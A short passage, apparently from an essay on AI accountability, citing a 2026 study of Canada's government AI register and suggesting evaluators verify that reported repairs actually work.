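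Companies can learn to imitate all these signs, so a reader who has only the text can be fooled. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems in the Canadian government's new AI register and found that the register obscured the human judgement, training and handling of uncertainty on which the systems depend. The researchers could identify what the entries left out, but someone would have to visit the departments to learn whether the register had changed any department's work. An evaluator inside an AI company can make a similar check in an afternoon by picking a repair that the last report listed as finished and asking to see it work.
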